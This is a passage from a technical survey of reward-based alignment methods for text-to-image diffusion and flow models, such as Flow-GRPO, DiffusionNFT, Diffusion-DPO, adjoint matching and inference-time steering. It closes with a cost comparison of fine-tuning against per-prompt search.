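where the sum runs over the steps and t′ is the time after t. In practice r is measured relative to an average. Each update then shifts the mean of a step towards the random noise that happened to precede a good image, and away from the noise that preceded a bad one. Nothing differentiates the reward, so an object detector or a text-recognition program will do.

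DPOK, which Fan and colleagues published in the same year, adds the KL penalty that DDPO lacks.

### Flow-GRPO

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and other recent flow models sample deterministically. RL then has no random steps to learn from, and the step probabilities in the formula above become expensive to compute. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replace the deterministic equation with a stochastic one that has the same distribution of images at every noise level. With h = t − t′, a step becomes

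xₜ′ = xₜ − h·v − h·(σₜ²/2t)·ε̂ + σₜ√h·z.

Here ε̂ = xₜ + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the noise in xₜ, and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The first two terms are the ordinary step. The third removes a little more noise than that step would, and the fourth replaces it with new noise. The noise level is σₜ = a√(t/(1 − t)) with a = 0.7. At a = 0.1 the images varied too little and training was slow, while very large values of a ruined the images and brought the reward to zero.

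Training repeats five operations:

1. Draw a group of images for one prompt with the stochastic sampler and store every intermediate state.
2. Score the finished images and compute each one's advantage, A = (r − group mean)/(group standard deviation).
3. For every stored step, compute ρ, its probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it.
4. Adjust the weights to increase min(ρA, clip(ρ)A), where clip(ρ) keeps the ratio close to 1, minus β times the KL divergence of that step from the base model's step.
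5. Generate new images with the updated weights.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is named for the group mean in operation 2. Older algorithms train a second network to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average. If one of four images shows the right number of giraffes and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are 1.73 for the correct image and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four images succeed or all four fail, the advantages are zero and the reward has no effect on that update.

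The KL penalty in operation 4 takes little compute because both steps are Gaussians with the same variance. Their KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σₜ²h, which is proportional to the squared difference between the two velocities.

Sampling images takes much of the training time, but Liu and colleagues found that rough images are good enough to learn from. Generating them in 10 steps instead of the usual 40 made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. The finished model still generates images in 40 steps.

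### What the training achieved

Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a 2.5-billion-parameter model, from 0.63 to 0.95. Accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.99 on the relative position of objects, from 0.50 to 0.95 on counting, and from 0.52 to 0.86 on giving each object the right colour. A separate run that rewarded correct lettering raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92.

The GenEval figure is limited evidence of general skill, because the training reward used the same kind of detector check and the training prompts came from GenEval's own templates. Liu and colleagues removed test prompts from the training set, but the reward was still nearly the same function as the benchmark's scorer. Their tests on unfamiliar material are better evidence. On 20 object classes absent from training, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. A model trained to draw two to four objects drew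 five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relations, the score for two-dimensional layout rose from 0.29 to 0.54, while the texture score fell slightly.

### DiffusionNFT and faster variants

Flow-GRPO has to store whole trajectories and can only learn from a stochastic sampler. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, avoid both constraints by learning on the forward process, the one that adds noise to clean images during pretraining. Their method generates images with any sampler and keeps only the finished pictures. It converts each reward to a number r between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means average for the prompt, then adds noise to the pictures again and fits the network to them. With the method's strength parameter at 1, the loss is

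r·‖vθ − v‖² + (1 − r)·‖(2v_old − vθ) − v‖²,

where v = ε − x₀ is the usual pretraining target and v_old is the velocity of the model that generated the images. The first term pulls the new velocity towards good images. In the second, 2v_old − vθ is the new velocity reflected about the old one, so fitting the reflection to a bad image pushes vθ the opposite way. When Zheng and colleagues removed this second term, the reward collapsed almost at once.

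The minimum is vθ = v_old + 2·Cov(r, v | xₜ), where the covariance is taken over the clean images that could have produced xₜ. Tilting the old model slightly towards r would change its velocity in the direction of this covariance, so each round is roughly a small tilt of a recent model, and the tilts accumulate.

DiffusionNFT trains without classifier-free guidance, so its GenEval score starts at only 0.24. The score rose to 0.98 in about 1,000 training steps, whereas Flow-GRPO needed over 5,000 to reach 0.95. Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO in elapsed time across four rewards.

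Other variants keep Flow-GRPO's basic scheme and change how it assigns credit. TempFlow-GRPO branches trajectories at chosen steps to see which of them mattered, and weights the steps by noise level. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SGA-Flow-GRPO*, also divide the credit among regions of the image, using the gradient of the reward. Their comparison on the same base model gives these figures:

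| Method | Training steps | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with guidance | 0 | 0.63 |
| Flow-GRPO | 4,800 | 0.92 |
| TempFlow-GRPO | 3,000 | 0.94 |
| DiffusionNFT | 1,700 | 0.94 |
| SGA-Flow-GRPO | 1,800 | 0.95 |

Training steps vary in how much work they involve, so the table shows only roughly how much faster the later methods are. The DiffusionNFT row also matches the result Zheng and colleagues published for a model trained on five rewards. If the row describes that model, it would understate how fast the method learns GenEval alone.

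The choice of sampler also affects how long training takes. *PRECISE* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that Flow-GRPO's step formula leaves excess noise in the image when the steps are large, because it computes the velocity before adding the fresh noise. The paper's sampler holds the predicted clean image fixed during a step and solves for the rest exactly. It matched the best result of earlier samplers in 13 to 53% less training time.

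### Diffusion-DPO

RL of this kind needs new images for every update. DPO can train on a fixed set of comparisons, because the formula for the tilted distribution can be solved for the reward. Taking logarithms of π(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z gives

r(x) = β log[π(x)/p(x)] + β log Z.

The logistic model behind ImageReward says that people prefer x⁺ to x⁻ with probability σ(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻)). Both images belong to the same prompt, so log Z cancels in the difference. Replacing π with the model being trained, q, and maximizing the probability of the observed choices gives the DPO loss:

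−log σ( β log[q(x⁺)/p(x⁺)] − β log[q(x⁻)/p(x⁻)] ).

The reward has disappeared, and what remains is a comparison of q with the base model p. For a diffusion model, though, q(x) is the same intractable probability that troubled RL. Diffusion-DPO, by Wallace and colleagues, makes two approximations, which *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) sets out. It writes the loss over the whole denoising path and uses Jensen's inequality to bound it by an average over single steps. It then replaces the log-probability of each step with a denoising error. Let e(x) be the trained network's squared error in predicting the noise added to x, minus the base model's error on the same noisy image. The final loss, in the form given by *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), is

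−log σ( −βTω·[e(x⁺) − e(x⁻)] ),

where T is the number of steps and ω is a weight that depends on the noise level. Training takes a pair from the dataset, adds noise to both images, and runs both networks on each. No sampling takes place.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two errors, so it can fall while the network gets worse at both images, as long as it gets worse faster at the rejected one. The pairs also usually come from other generators, so the model gets no feedback on its own mistakes. Among later versions, D3PO takes its noisy images from the model's own sampling runs, according to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), and Diffusion-KTO learns from single images rather than pairs, according to *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025).

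### Backpropagating the reward

If the reward is differentiable, its gradient shows how each pixel should change, which is far more information than one score per image. Reward feedback learning (ReFL), the tuning method published with ImageReward, runs the sampler to a randomly chosen late step without recording gradients. It then calls the model once more to predict the clean image, scores that prediction, and backpropagates through that last call to update the weights.

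*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduces DRaFT, a method from Clark and colleagues that differentiates through the whole sampling run. This uses a great deal of memory, and the gradient can explode over dozens of steps, so the variant DRaFT-K backpropagates through only the last K steps. *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) reports that backpropagating through only one step made learning substantially more efficient. AlignProp, from Prabhudesai and colleagues, also treats the sampler as one differentiable function.

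These methods learn quickly. In experiments on Stable Diffusion, DRaFT reached higher rewards sooner than RL, according to *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025). But the shortened gradient reaches only the late steps, when the image's layout is largely settled. The gradient also pushes the model toward any pixel pattern the reward model overrates, and nothing in the basic objective prevents this.

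### Which methods have the tilted target as their optimum

The methods differ in where they would end up if training ran until the objective stopped improving.

| Method | What keeps the model near the base | Optimum of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO, DRaFT, AlignProp | Early stopping | Only the top-scoring images |
| ReFL | Continued training on captioned images | No stated tilt |
| DiffusionNFT | Small steps from a recent model; early stopping | No fixed tilt |
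| DPOK, Flow-GRPO | KL penalty at each step | Tilted target, with a bias that depends on the sampler's noise |
| Diffusion-DPO | Comparison with the base model in the loss | Tilted target, apart from the two approximations |
| Adjoint matching | KL penalty and a special noise level | Tilted target |

Unlike early stopping, a KL penalty can preserve image quality without giving up reward. Liu and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO on GenEval with and without the penalty and reached 0.95 both times. An automatic image-quality score on other prompts fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. The run with the penalty took longer.

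The bias in the fourth row comes from the starting noise. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adjoint Matching* that training changes the denoising steps but not the distribution of the starting noise. The penalized optimum is therefore a separate tilt for each starting noise, and noises that lead to better images do not become more frequent. In the earlier example with two noisy states, only state B led to excellent images, and the tilted distribution at λ = 3 passed through it 74% of the time. If the starting noise alone determined the state, B would stay at 10% regardless of training, and excellent images would make up 8% of the output instead of 60%. With a fully deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the whole image, so the penalized training has no effect.

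The remedy is to train with enough noise that the finished image no longer depends on its starting point. For the simple flow recipe, this "memoryless" noise level is σₜ = √(2t/(1 − t)), which is infinite at the start and falls to zero at the end. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only training at this level lets the network sample from the tilted distribution with any sampler, including the deterministic one. As Zou and colleagues note, Flow-GRPO's noise has the same shape but a factor of 0.7 in place of √2, so the theorem does not cover it. Dividing the rewards by the group's standard deviation adds a second discrepancy, because it makes the effective λ vary between prompts and during training.

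Adjoint matching, the algorithm in the same paper, uses the memoryless noise and a differentiable reward. It samples a path, computes the gradient of the reward at the finished image, and carries this gradient back through the base model's steps, which gives a vector gₜ for each step. It then fits the network by least squares to the target

v_base(xₜ) − [t/(1 − t)]·gₜ.

At the optimum, the average of gₜ over the paths through xₜ is ∇ log E[exp(λr) | xₜ], the exact correction for sampling the tilted distribution. During training, gₜ differs from the true gradient of the objective because the algorithm leaves out terms that take a lot of computation. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) explains that these terms average to zero at the optimum, so leaving them out doesn't change the optimum.

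### Reward Score Matching

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that most of these algorithms are regressions of the same kind. Let s be the score, which a velocity network also determines. DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO, ReFL, DRaFT and adjoint matching all minimize a weighted version of

‖sθ − (s_base + Ψ)‖² + c·‖sθ − s_old‖²,

where Ψ is an estimate of ∇ log E[exp(λr) | xₜ] and the second term limits how far one update can go. When a method has no KL penalty, the pull towards s_base vanishes and only the push from the reward is left. Reward-gradient guidance estimates the same Ψ during sampling. Fine-tuning thus stores in the weights a correction that steering computes afresh for each image.

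The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate Ψ. ReFL takes the gradient of the reward at the predicted clean image, as guidance does, and has the same bias when the image is still very noisy. DRaFT uses the finished image, but only for the steps its gradient reaches. The RL methods multiply the final reward by the random noise added at each step. This estimate is unbiased but has very high variance, particularly near the end of sampling. Diffusion-DPO does not fit the formula, and DiffusionNFT is closely related to it but not an exact case.

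Lee and colleagues used this analysis to redesign several algorithms. For gradient methods, they replaced the reward gradient at the predicted image with the one at the finished image and gave the early, noisy steps more weight. The reward then rose substantially faster on prompts that require both correct content and visual appeal. For RL on GenEval, they devoted more of the sampling to the early steps, which largely determine what the picture contains. This version reached 0.97 with about a fifth of the estimated training compute of TempFlow-GRPO, although they read the older method's curve off a published graph rather than rerunning it. They say their redesigns do not eliminate reward hacking.

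*FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared seven implementations on a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that samples in a few steps. Methods that use the reward's gradient did best when that gradient existed and was practical to compute, and ReFL alone was a strong baseline. For other rewards, DiffusionNFT-type methods generally reached high scores in relatively few training steps.

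### What runs after training

Developers often train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead of all the weights. For each chosen weight matrix W, the adapter is a pair of thin matrices B and A, and the layer uses W + c·BA in place of W, where c is a constant. Zheng and colleagues use rank 32. At that rank, the adapter for a 1,500 by 1,500 matrix has 96,000 trainable numbers, compared with 2.25 million in W.

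After training, the developer can add c·BA to W once and discard the adapter. The merged network has the same size and shape as the base model, so generating an image takes as long as before with the same sampler and settings. Generation requires no reward model or extra candidates. A model trained by DiffusionNFT can need only half as many model calls as its base, because it works without classifier-free guidance.

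Merging also fixes the reward and its strength. A developer can scale BA before adding it, but the result may not be the tilted distribution for a different λ.

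## What access to the reward and the model each method needs

A developer's access to the reward and the generator often determines the choice of method before cost or quality does. The reward may be a score from another company's server, a dataset of human preferences, or a check that works only on certain prompts. The developer may have the generator's weights, or only a web service that accepts prompts.

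The table below includes three methods not described so far. *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons* (Yeh, Lee and Chen, 2025) describes a method that steers each denoising step using scores alone. *Test-Time Scaling of Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models* (Lian, Zhao and Schön, 2026) adapts particle methods to flow models. Methods like these and FK steering are generally called sequential Monte Carlo (SMC). *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents FAV, which fine-tunes generators that need only one or a few steps. For the fine-tuning methods, from DDPO down, every column except the last describes the training run.

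| Method | Black-box score is enough | Needs reward gradients | Preference pairs are enough | Reward calls on unfinished images | Needs model weights | Needs control of the sampler | Needs a stochastic sampler | Needs memory for a backward pass | Needs the reward when serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Zero-order noise search | Yes | No | No | No | No | Starting noise | No | No | Yes |
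| Gradient noise search (ReNO) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Starting noise | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward-gradient guidance | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| FK steering, SVDD | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Noise-rejuvenated SMC | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sampling Demons | Yes | No | No | Completes them first | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
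| DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DiffusionNFT | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Diffusion-DPO | Yes, by ranking pairs | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| ReFL | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| DRaFT, AlignProp | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Adjoint matching | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
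| FAV | Yes | Optional | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

Guidance and particle methods don't change the weights, but they have to run the network on arbitrary noisy images, which in practice requires a copy of the model. Flow-GRPO needs a stochastic sampler only during training, and the finished model can use a deterministic one.

Backpropagation takes memory because it stores every layer's intermediate results until the gradient reaches that layer. Flow-GRPO backpropagates through one network call at a time, while DRaFT backpropagates through several linked calls and has to store the results for all of them, so two methods with the same entry can need very different hardware. Methods without a backward pass need much less memory. On Stable Diffusion 3, Lian and colleagues measured a peak of 26.1 GiB for best-of-4, compared with 20.5 GiB for plain sampling.

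### A vision-language model behind a paid API

The reward may come from a large vision-language model that a company sells through an API. Gradient guidance, ReFL and DRaFT can't use such a reward, because the API returns text or a number but not how that output would change if a pixel changed. Best-of-n works well because it sends the API only finished images. FK steering also works in principle, but most of its calls would send blurry predictions of the finished image.

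Sampling Demons avoid the blur by completing each picture before asking for a score. Each of the T denoising steps has four parts:

1. Draw K random noises and take a trial step with each.
2. From each trial state, run the deterministic sampler to the end and score the resulting image, which gives Rₖ.
3. Give each noise the weight tanh((Rₖ − mean)/τ), where τ is the standard deviation of the K scores.
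4. Add up the weighted noises, rescale the sum to the typical length of Gaussian noise, and take the real step with it.

A noise sample that scores below average gets a negative weight, so the actual step moves away from it. The sampler has to be stochastic, because a deterministic one has no noise to choose.

The trial state could develop into other images, so the completed image's score is still an estimate. Yeh and colleagues compared this estimate with the average aesthetic score over stochastic completions. With 20 completion steps, the difference had a standard deviation of 0.08 at low noise and 0.40 near the start of sampling. A consistency model, which turns a noisy image into a clean one in a single call, cut the time per completion from 1.94 to 0.18 seconds but raised the standard deviations to 0.17 and 0.49.

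The method makes K × T reward calls per image. With K and T both 16, that is 256 calls, and a Stable Diffusion 1.4 image took five minutes on a consumer GPU. The average aesthetic score was 6.72, whereas best-of-n levelled off at about 6.5 after 800 calls and more than ten minutes. The aesthetic score was used both to select the images and to evaluate them. In a longer run on other prompts, steering by the aesthetic score raised it from 5.34 to 7.35 but left ImageReward at about zero, where it had started. If each reward call cost one cent, the 256-call image would cost $2.56 and a best-of-16 image would cost 16 cents.

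Yeh and colleagues tried the method with two commercial models, Gemini Pro 1.0 and GPT-4 Turbo. They told the model to act as, for example, a journalist who needs an eye-catching picture, and had it choose between the image expected from the current state and the one expected from a trial step. A trial step scored 0.5 if the model chose its image and −0.5 otherwise. PickScore, which was not used for steering, gave 14 of the 16 results higher scores than unsteered samples, which is encouraging but a small test.

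A developer whose reward comes from an API can get gradients from a substitute model. Uehara and colleagues suggest guiding the particles with an imperfect differentiable model and reweighting them with the exact black-box score. For example, PickScore could supply the gradients and the API could supply the scores. A developer who runs a vision-language model on their own hardware doesn't need a substitute, because they can backpropagate through its weights. Online RL can also use API scores, but it makes all its API calls during training.

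### Preference data without a reward model

Sometimes a developer has human preference data but no way to score new images. Diffusion-DPO can work from that data alone, but none of the steering methods can.

The developer can instead fit a reward model to the choices first, as Xu and colleagues did for ImageReward. This takes an extra training run and introduces the reward model's errors, but it lets the developer use the other methods in the table and score images that nobody has compared. A model tuned with DPO can also serve as a reward afterwards.

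### A hosted generator with only a prompt and a seed

If a service takes a prompt and a seed and returns only the finished image, best-of-n is the one method in the table that works. Guidance and particle methods need the partly denoised images, and fine-tuning needs the model's weights.

Zero-order noise search doesn't work through a service that accepts a seed but not the noise itself. The seed fixes the starting noise, but the search needs to try noises close to a good one, and neighbouring seeds such as 41 and 42 produce unrelated noises. Searching over seeds is therefore the same as best-of-n. If the service accepted the noise as an input, zero-order search would work without access to the weights.

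The picker runs outside the service, so the developer can still use any reward that scores a finished image, including a score from an API or a person.

### An answer key that covers only the training prompts

GenEval's detector needs a list of the objects in the prompt. For "a photo of three giraffes", the list has one entry, giraffe, with a count of three. Flow-GRPO could train on this check because its training prompts came from templates, so the list was known for each one. A user who types "my grandmother's kitchen on a Sunday" supplies no list. Steering with this check would need a list for every request, whereas the fine-tuned model no longer needs the check.

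Steering on such prompts requires a replacement for the missing key. A language model could extract a list from the prompt, or a vision-language model could judge directly whether the image matches the prompt. Singhal et al. and Lian et al. both steer with ImageReward and use GenEval only for evaluation. Their GenEval results therefore depend on how well ImageReward approximates the detector, and steering with the detector itself might achieve more. Lettering is easier because users often put the words they want in quotation marks, and a text-recognition program can check the image for those words at serving time.

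Other rewards exist only at serving time. Yeh and colleagues built an interface that shows a user 16 candidates at each step and gives the chosen one a reward of +1 and the others −1. In a demonstration, one author steered towards a reference picture of a cat, and the result's similarity to it, measured by an image-recognition network, rose from about 0.6 to 0.71. Fine-tuning could not have used these choices in advance, because they depended on what the user wanted at that moment.

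### Why FK steering failed on flow models

Flow models normally sample deterministically, so the copies that FK steering makes of a promising particle stay identical. Lian and colleagues ran SMC with deterministic sampling and four particles on Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3). The average perceptual difference (LPIPS) between the final images fell to 0.154, from 0.688 for independent samples. The average ImageReward score still rose from 1.081 to 1.282, because the copies came from high-scoring particles.

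The obvious remedy is to make the sampler stochastic. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) do this in *Inference-Time Scaling for Flow Models via Stochastic Generation and Rollover Budget Forcing*, using the same kind of conversion as Flow-GRPO. They also switch to the noise schedule typical of diffusion models, which makes the candidates more varied. Their method moves to the next step as soon as it finds a better candidate and saves the unused model calls for later steps. They report that both sampler changes improved particle methods on flow models for prompts that involve counting or several objects.

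Lian and colleagues got the opposite result when they applied FK steering, with its added randomness, to three flow models. They used ImageReward for steering in all runs and averaged the GenEval scores over four images per prompt, with no selection at the end.

| Model | Plain sampling | FK steering | Noise-rejuvenated SMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.718 | 0.636 | 0.748 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.663 | 0.467 | 0.673 |
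| Z-Image | 0.756 | 0.628 | 0.775 |

The added noise is a more likely cause than the selection. Even without steering, replacing SD3's deterministic solver with a stochastic one lowered GenEval to 0.585. A poor conversion may explain this drop, though. The stochastic equation in the paper's appendix adds fresh noise without the correction that Flow-GRPO and Kim et al. use to remove old noise. If the tested solver also lacked this correction, the images would have been too noisy, and a better conversion might have avoided the loss.

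Noise-rejuvenated SMC keeps the deterministic solver and adds randomness only when it resamples. After copying a particle, it computes the predicted clean image x̂₀, draws new Gaussian noise ε′ and replaces the particle with

xₜ = (1 − t)x̂₀ + tε′.

The copies share a predicted image but have different noise, so they can develop differently. As t falls, the replacement changes the particle less. After the replacement, the method takes one more deterministic step and scores the new prediction, because an immediate score would be less reliable.

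In the SD3 experiments, this raised the perceptual difference between particles from 0.154 to 0.367, still well below that of independent samples. The replacement also changes the base distribution slightly, since x̂₀ is an average, not a real sample. Without selection, it lowered SD3's GenEval score from 0.718 to 0.706. A simpler variant that adds noise directly to each resampled particle scored 0.729 with a moderate amount of noise and 0.589 with twice as much.

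Despite the gains in the table, a user who wants one picture may do about as well with best-of-n as with this method. On SD3, Lian and colleagues gave each method 200 model calls and kept only the image with the highest ImageReward score. Best-of-4 scored 0.3097 on HPSv2, which was not used for selection, and took 14.6 seconds. Noise-rejuvenated SMC scored 0.3102 and took 18.7 seconds. FK steering scored 0.2965.

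### What few-step models allow

Developers often distill a slow generator into one that needs one to four steps. A one-step generator produces no half-finished images, so FK steering has nothing to resample midway and Flow-GRPO has no sequence of decisions to train on. Best-of-n still works and takes little compute, and ReNO can search the starting noise if the reward is differentiable.

Models with a few steps leave more options, such as RadAG, which guided a four-step generator. Many few-step generators are flow maps, which jump directly from one noise level to another and may add fresh noise between jumps. These jumps don't follow the equations that Flow-GRPO and adjoint matching assume. *Know Your Step* (2026) adapts RL to flow maps by adding noise to each one-step clean prediction and giving each step its own reward, which need not be differentiable.

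A flow map provides a sharper preview of the finished image than the usual averaged prediction. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) steers a four-step version of FLUX.1-dev with reward gradients computed through these previews. Its rewards include a vision-language model's answers to questions about the image. Distilling the flow map took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs, so the method requires the original weights and some training.

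FAV fine-tunes few-step models without using their internal steps. It generates a batch of images and calculates how each image x should move to bring the batch closer to the tilted target:

φ(x) = E[k(x′, x)·(∇ log p(x′) + λ∇r(x′)) + ∇k(x′, x)].

The average is over the other generated images x′, k measures how similar two images are, and the last gradient is taken with respect to x′. The first term moves x towards images that the base model often produces, the second towards higher reward, and the third away from its neighbours. Training then fits the generator so that the noise that produced x now produces x + φ(x). FAV estimates ∇ log p from a sample of base-model images, so it needs no probabilities from the model. If the reward has no gradient, FAV can estimate one from reward values alone.

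In a toy problem with eight clusters of points, FAV came closer to the tilted target than policy-gradient RL and adjoint matching, which both did much worse when the sampler had few steps. The comparison somewhat favoured FAV, because the other two methods had to treat a flow map's average velocity over a jump as the velocity at a single moment. FAV also worked on several kinds of image generator, including SANA-Sprint, a fast text-to-image model that produces 1,024-pixel images. The rewards were a human preference score and an explicit-content detector.

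## When a training run costs less than searching for every image

A developer who has the generator's weights and a suitable reward can often choose between searching on every request and training once. Which costs less depends mostly on how many prompts the model will serve before a newer one replaces it.

### The break-even number of prompts

Let g be the seconds it takes to sample one image, d the seconds to decode it and s the seconds a picker needs to score it. Serving M prompts with best-of-N takes M·N(g + d + s) GPU-seconds. Fine-tuning for H GPU-hours takes 3600·H seconds, and each prompt then takes g + d seconds, because merged weights run exactly as fast as the original ones. The two totals are equal when

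M = 3600·H / [N(g + d + s) − (g + d)].

The denominator is the GPU time that training saves on each prompt.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) applies this formula to measured times for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and its public Flow-GRPO version. On an A100, both models take 1.75 seconds per image, including 0.04 seconds for decoding. The picker, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model that answers one yes-or-no question about each image, adds 0.04 seconds per image. Best-of-16 therefore takes 28.7 seconds per prompt, nearly 27 seconds more than the fine-tuned model. At that rate, the time saved equals 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts.

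A service with 10,000 prompts a day takes 13 days to save as many GPU-hours as the training run used. Best-of-16 would use about 80 GPU-hours a day, enough to keep three or four A100s running constantly, while generating one image per prompt with the fine-tuned model would use about five. A design studio that sends 100 prompts a day would need more than three and a half years to save the same number of GPU-hours.

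Bhatnagar calculated the break-even points for best-of-16 and best-of-32. The other rows in this table follow from his timings.

| Search | Seconds per prompt | Prompts that repay 1,000 GPU-hours | Days at 10,000 prompts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 57.4 | 65,000 | 6 |
| Best-of-16 | 28.7 | 134,000 | 13 |
| Best-of-16, stopping weak candidates early | 15.1 | 270,000 | 27 |
| Best-of-4 | 7.2 | 665,000 | 67 |
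| Best-of-16, sampling ten times as fast | 4.0 | 946,000 | 95 |

Reducing the search from 16 images per prompt to 4 multiplies the break-even number by five, because the search then generates only 3 extra images instead of 15.

Early stopping runs all 16 candidates for 16 of the 40 steps, then the picker scores a preview of each and the best two are finished. This matched the accuracy of the full search with 53% of the compute, but Bhatnagar chose this setting after seeing the test results. The setting he had fixed in advance stopped at step 8 and finished one image. Its accuracy was 1.2 percentage points below that of the full search on the 87 prompts he used to choose it, and 7.2 points below on the 398 test prompts.

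The last row assumes that sampling takes 0.17 seconds, as it might after distillation to a few steps, while decoding and picking take as long as before. A 38-billion-parameter picker that Bhatnagar also tried took 0.18 seconds per image, which adds about 8% to the compute time of best-of-16 at the original sampling speed but more than 50% at the faster speed. A faster sampler would also shorten training, since RL spends much of its time generating images. If H fell tenfold as well, the break-even point would drop to about 95,000 prompts, lower than for the slow model.

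The same calculation works for any steering method if you replace N(g + d + s) with that method's time per image. RadAG added only 1.25 seconds per image in Jeon and Kim's timings, so on the same kind of GPU, 1,000 hours of training would match the time RadAG adds over 2.9 million images and save time only beyond that.

Training can save compute overall even when it doesn't replace a search. Bhatnagar timed DiffusionNFT's guidance-free version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 0.90 seconds per image, which is 0.85 seconds less than the base model takes to generate a single image with guidance. At that rate, the time saved would equal 1,000 GPU-hours of training after 4.2 million images.

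### How many GPU-hours a training run takes

The serving times above were measured, but the training time H is second-hand. For Flow-GRPO, Bhatnagar takes it from the code repository's issue tracker, where the owner wrote that the GenEval model needs about 2,000 GPU-hours on A800s. He counts these as A100 hours and gets a break-even point of about 267,000 prompts.

Newer recipes need much less GPU time. In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a GenEval score of 0.95 for the same base model after about 90 hours on H100s, which are faster than A100s. Bhatnagar finds that even if each H100 hour counts as three A100 hours, training takes less total GPU time than searching after about 36,000 prompts, or less than four days at 10,000 prompts a day.

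The method estimates the model's probability of generating an image by adding noise back to the finished image, instead of using the stored sampling steps. That change alone made training 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. It also allowed training images to be generated with a deterministic sampler in 10 steps, where the stochastic sampler needed about 40. Together, the two changes made training 4.68 times as fast. The choice of RL objective mattered little, as four objectives all scored between 0.94 and 0.96 with the new estimate and the deterministic sampler.

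Li, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Group Policy Optimization*, shortened training by selecting prompts as the model learned. Groups with identical rewards provide no training signal, so their method favours prompts whose rewards vary most within the group. The selected prompts get harder as the model improves. The method reached a score of 0.944, the peak of their own Flow-GRPO run, in 160 H100-hours, twice as fast as that run.

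These reports also let us estimate how much compute the older methods use. The figures below are for GenEval training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and again count one H100 hour as three A100 hours.

| Run | Reported or implied GPU-hours | As A100 hours | Prompts to break even with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, according to the repository's owner | 2,000 (A800) | 2,000 | 267,000 |
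| Flow-GRPO, implied by Choi and colleagues | 414 (H100) | 1,240 | 166,000 |
| Flow-GRPO, implied by Li and colleagues | 320 (H100) | 960 | 128,000 |
| DiffusionNFT, implied by Choi and colleagues | 180 (H100) | 540 | 72,000 |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 160 (H100) | 480 | 64,000 |
| Method of Choi and colleagues | 90 (H100) | 270 | 36,000 |

The three estimates for Flow-GRPO differ by a factor of two. The conversion rate is rough and the runs stop at slightly different scores, but the efficiency of the code may also contribute. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* compares the measured training time with the time the necessary computations should take. The overhead was above 75% for the official Flow-GRPO code and below 10% for the paper's own code.

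Training compute also depends on the reward. In *FlowAWR* (2026), which also trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one update takes 0.25 GPU-hours with the GenEval reward and 0.13 with a text-recognition reward.

A training method with faster steps can use almost as much compute as a slower one if it needs more steps. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) fine-tunes a video generator by backpropagating a reward. Each step took 24 seconds on 16 A100s, against 75 seconds for Flow-GRPO, which has to generate a group of videos for every prompt. But Diffusion-DRF took 1,500 steps to reach its best checkpoint, while Flow-GRPO took 500, so the totals were 158 GPU-hours for Diffusion-DRF and 167 for Flow-GRPO.

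Some papers report elapsed time instead. For an image editor based on FLUX.1, *MT-EditFlow* (2026) reports 34 hours for about 700 steps of GRPO on B200 GPUs and 21 hours for a DiffusionNFT-type method. Multiplying these times by the number of GPUs gives H.

### What the formula leaves out

H should include every run that a developer needs to get one good model, but published figures usually cover only the successful one. *WTF?!* (2026) counts GPU-hours up to the checkpoint it displays and leaves out evaluation. The experiments in *Flow-DPPO* (2026) took about 140,000 GPU-hours, of which 90,000 went into the main results. Most of that was spent comparing several methods and rewards on three base models. A developer with a settled recipe wouldn't repeat those comparisons, but a new reward usually requires trying several learning rates and KL penalties, and some of those runs will fail.

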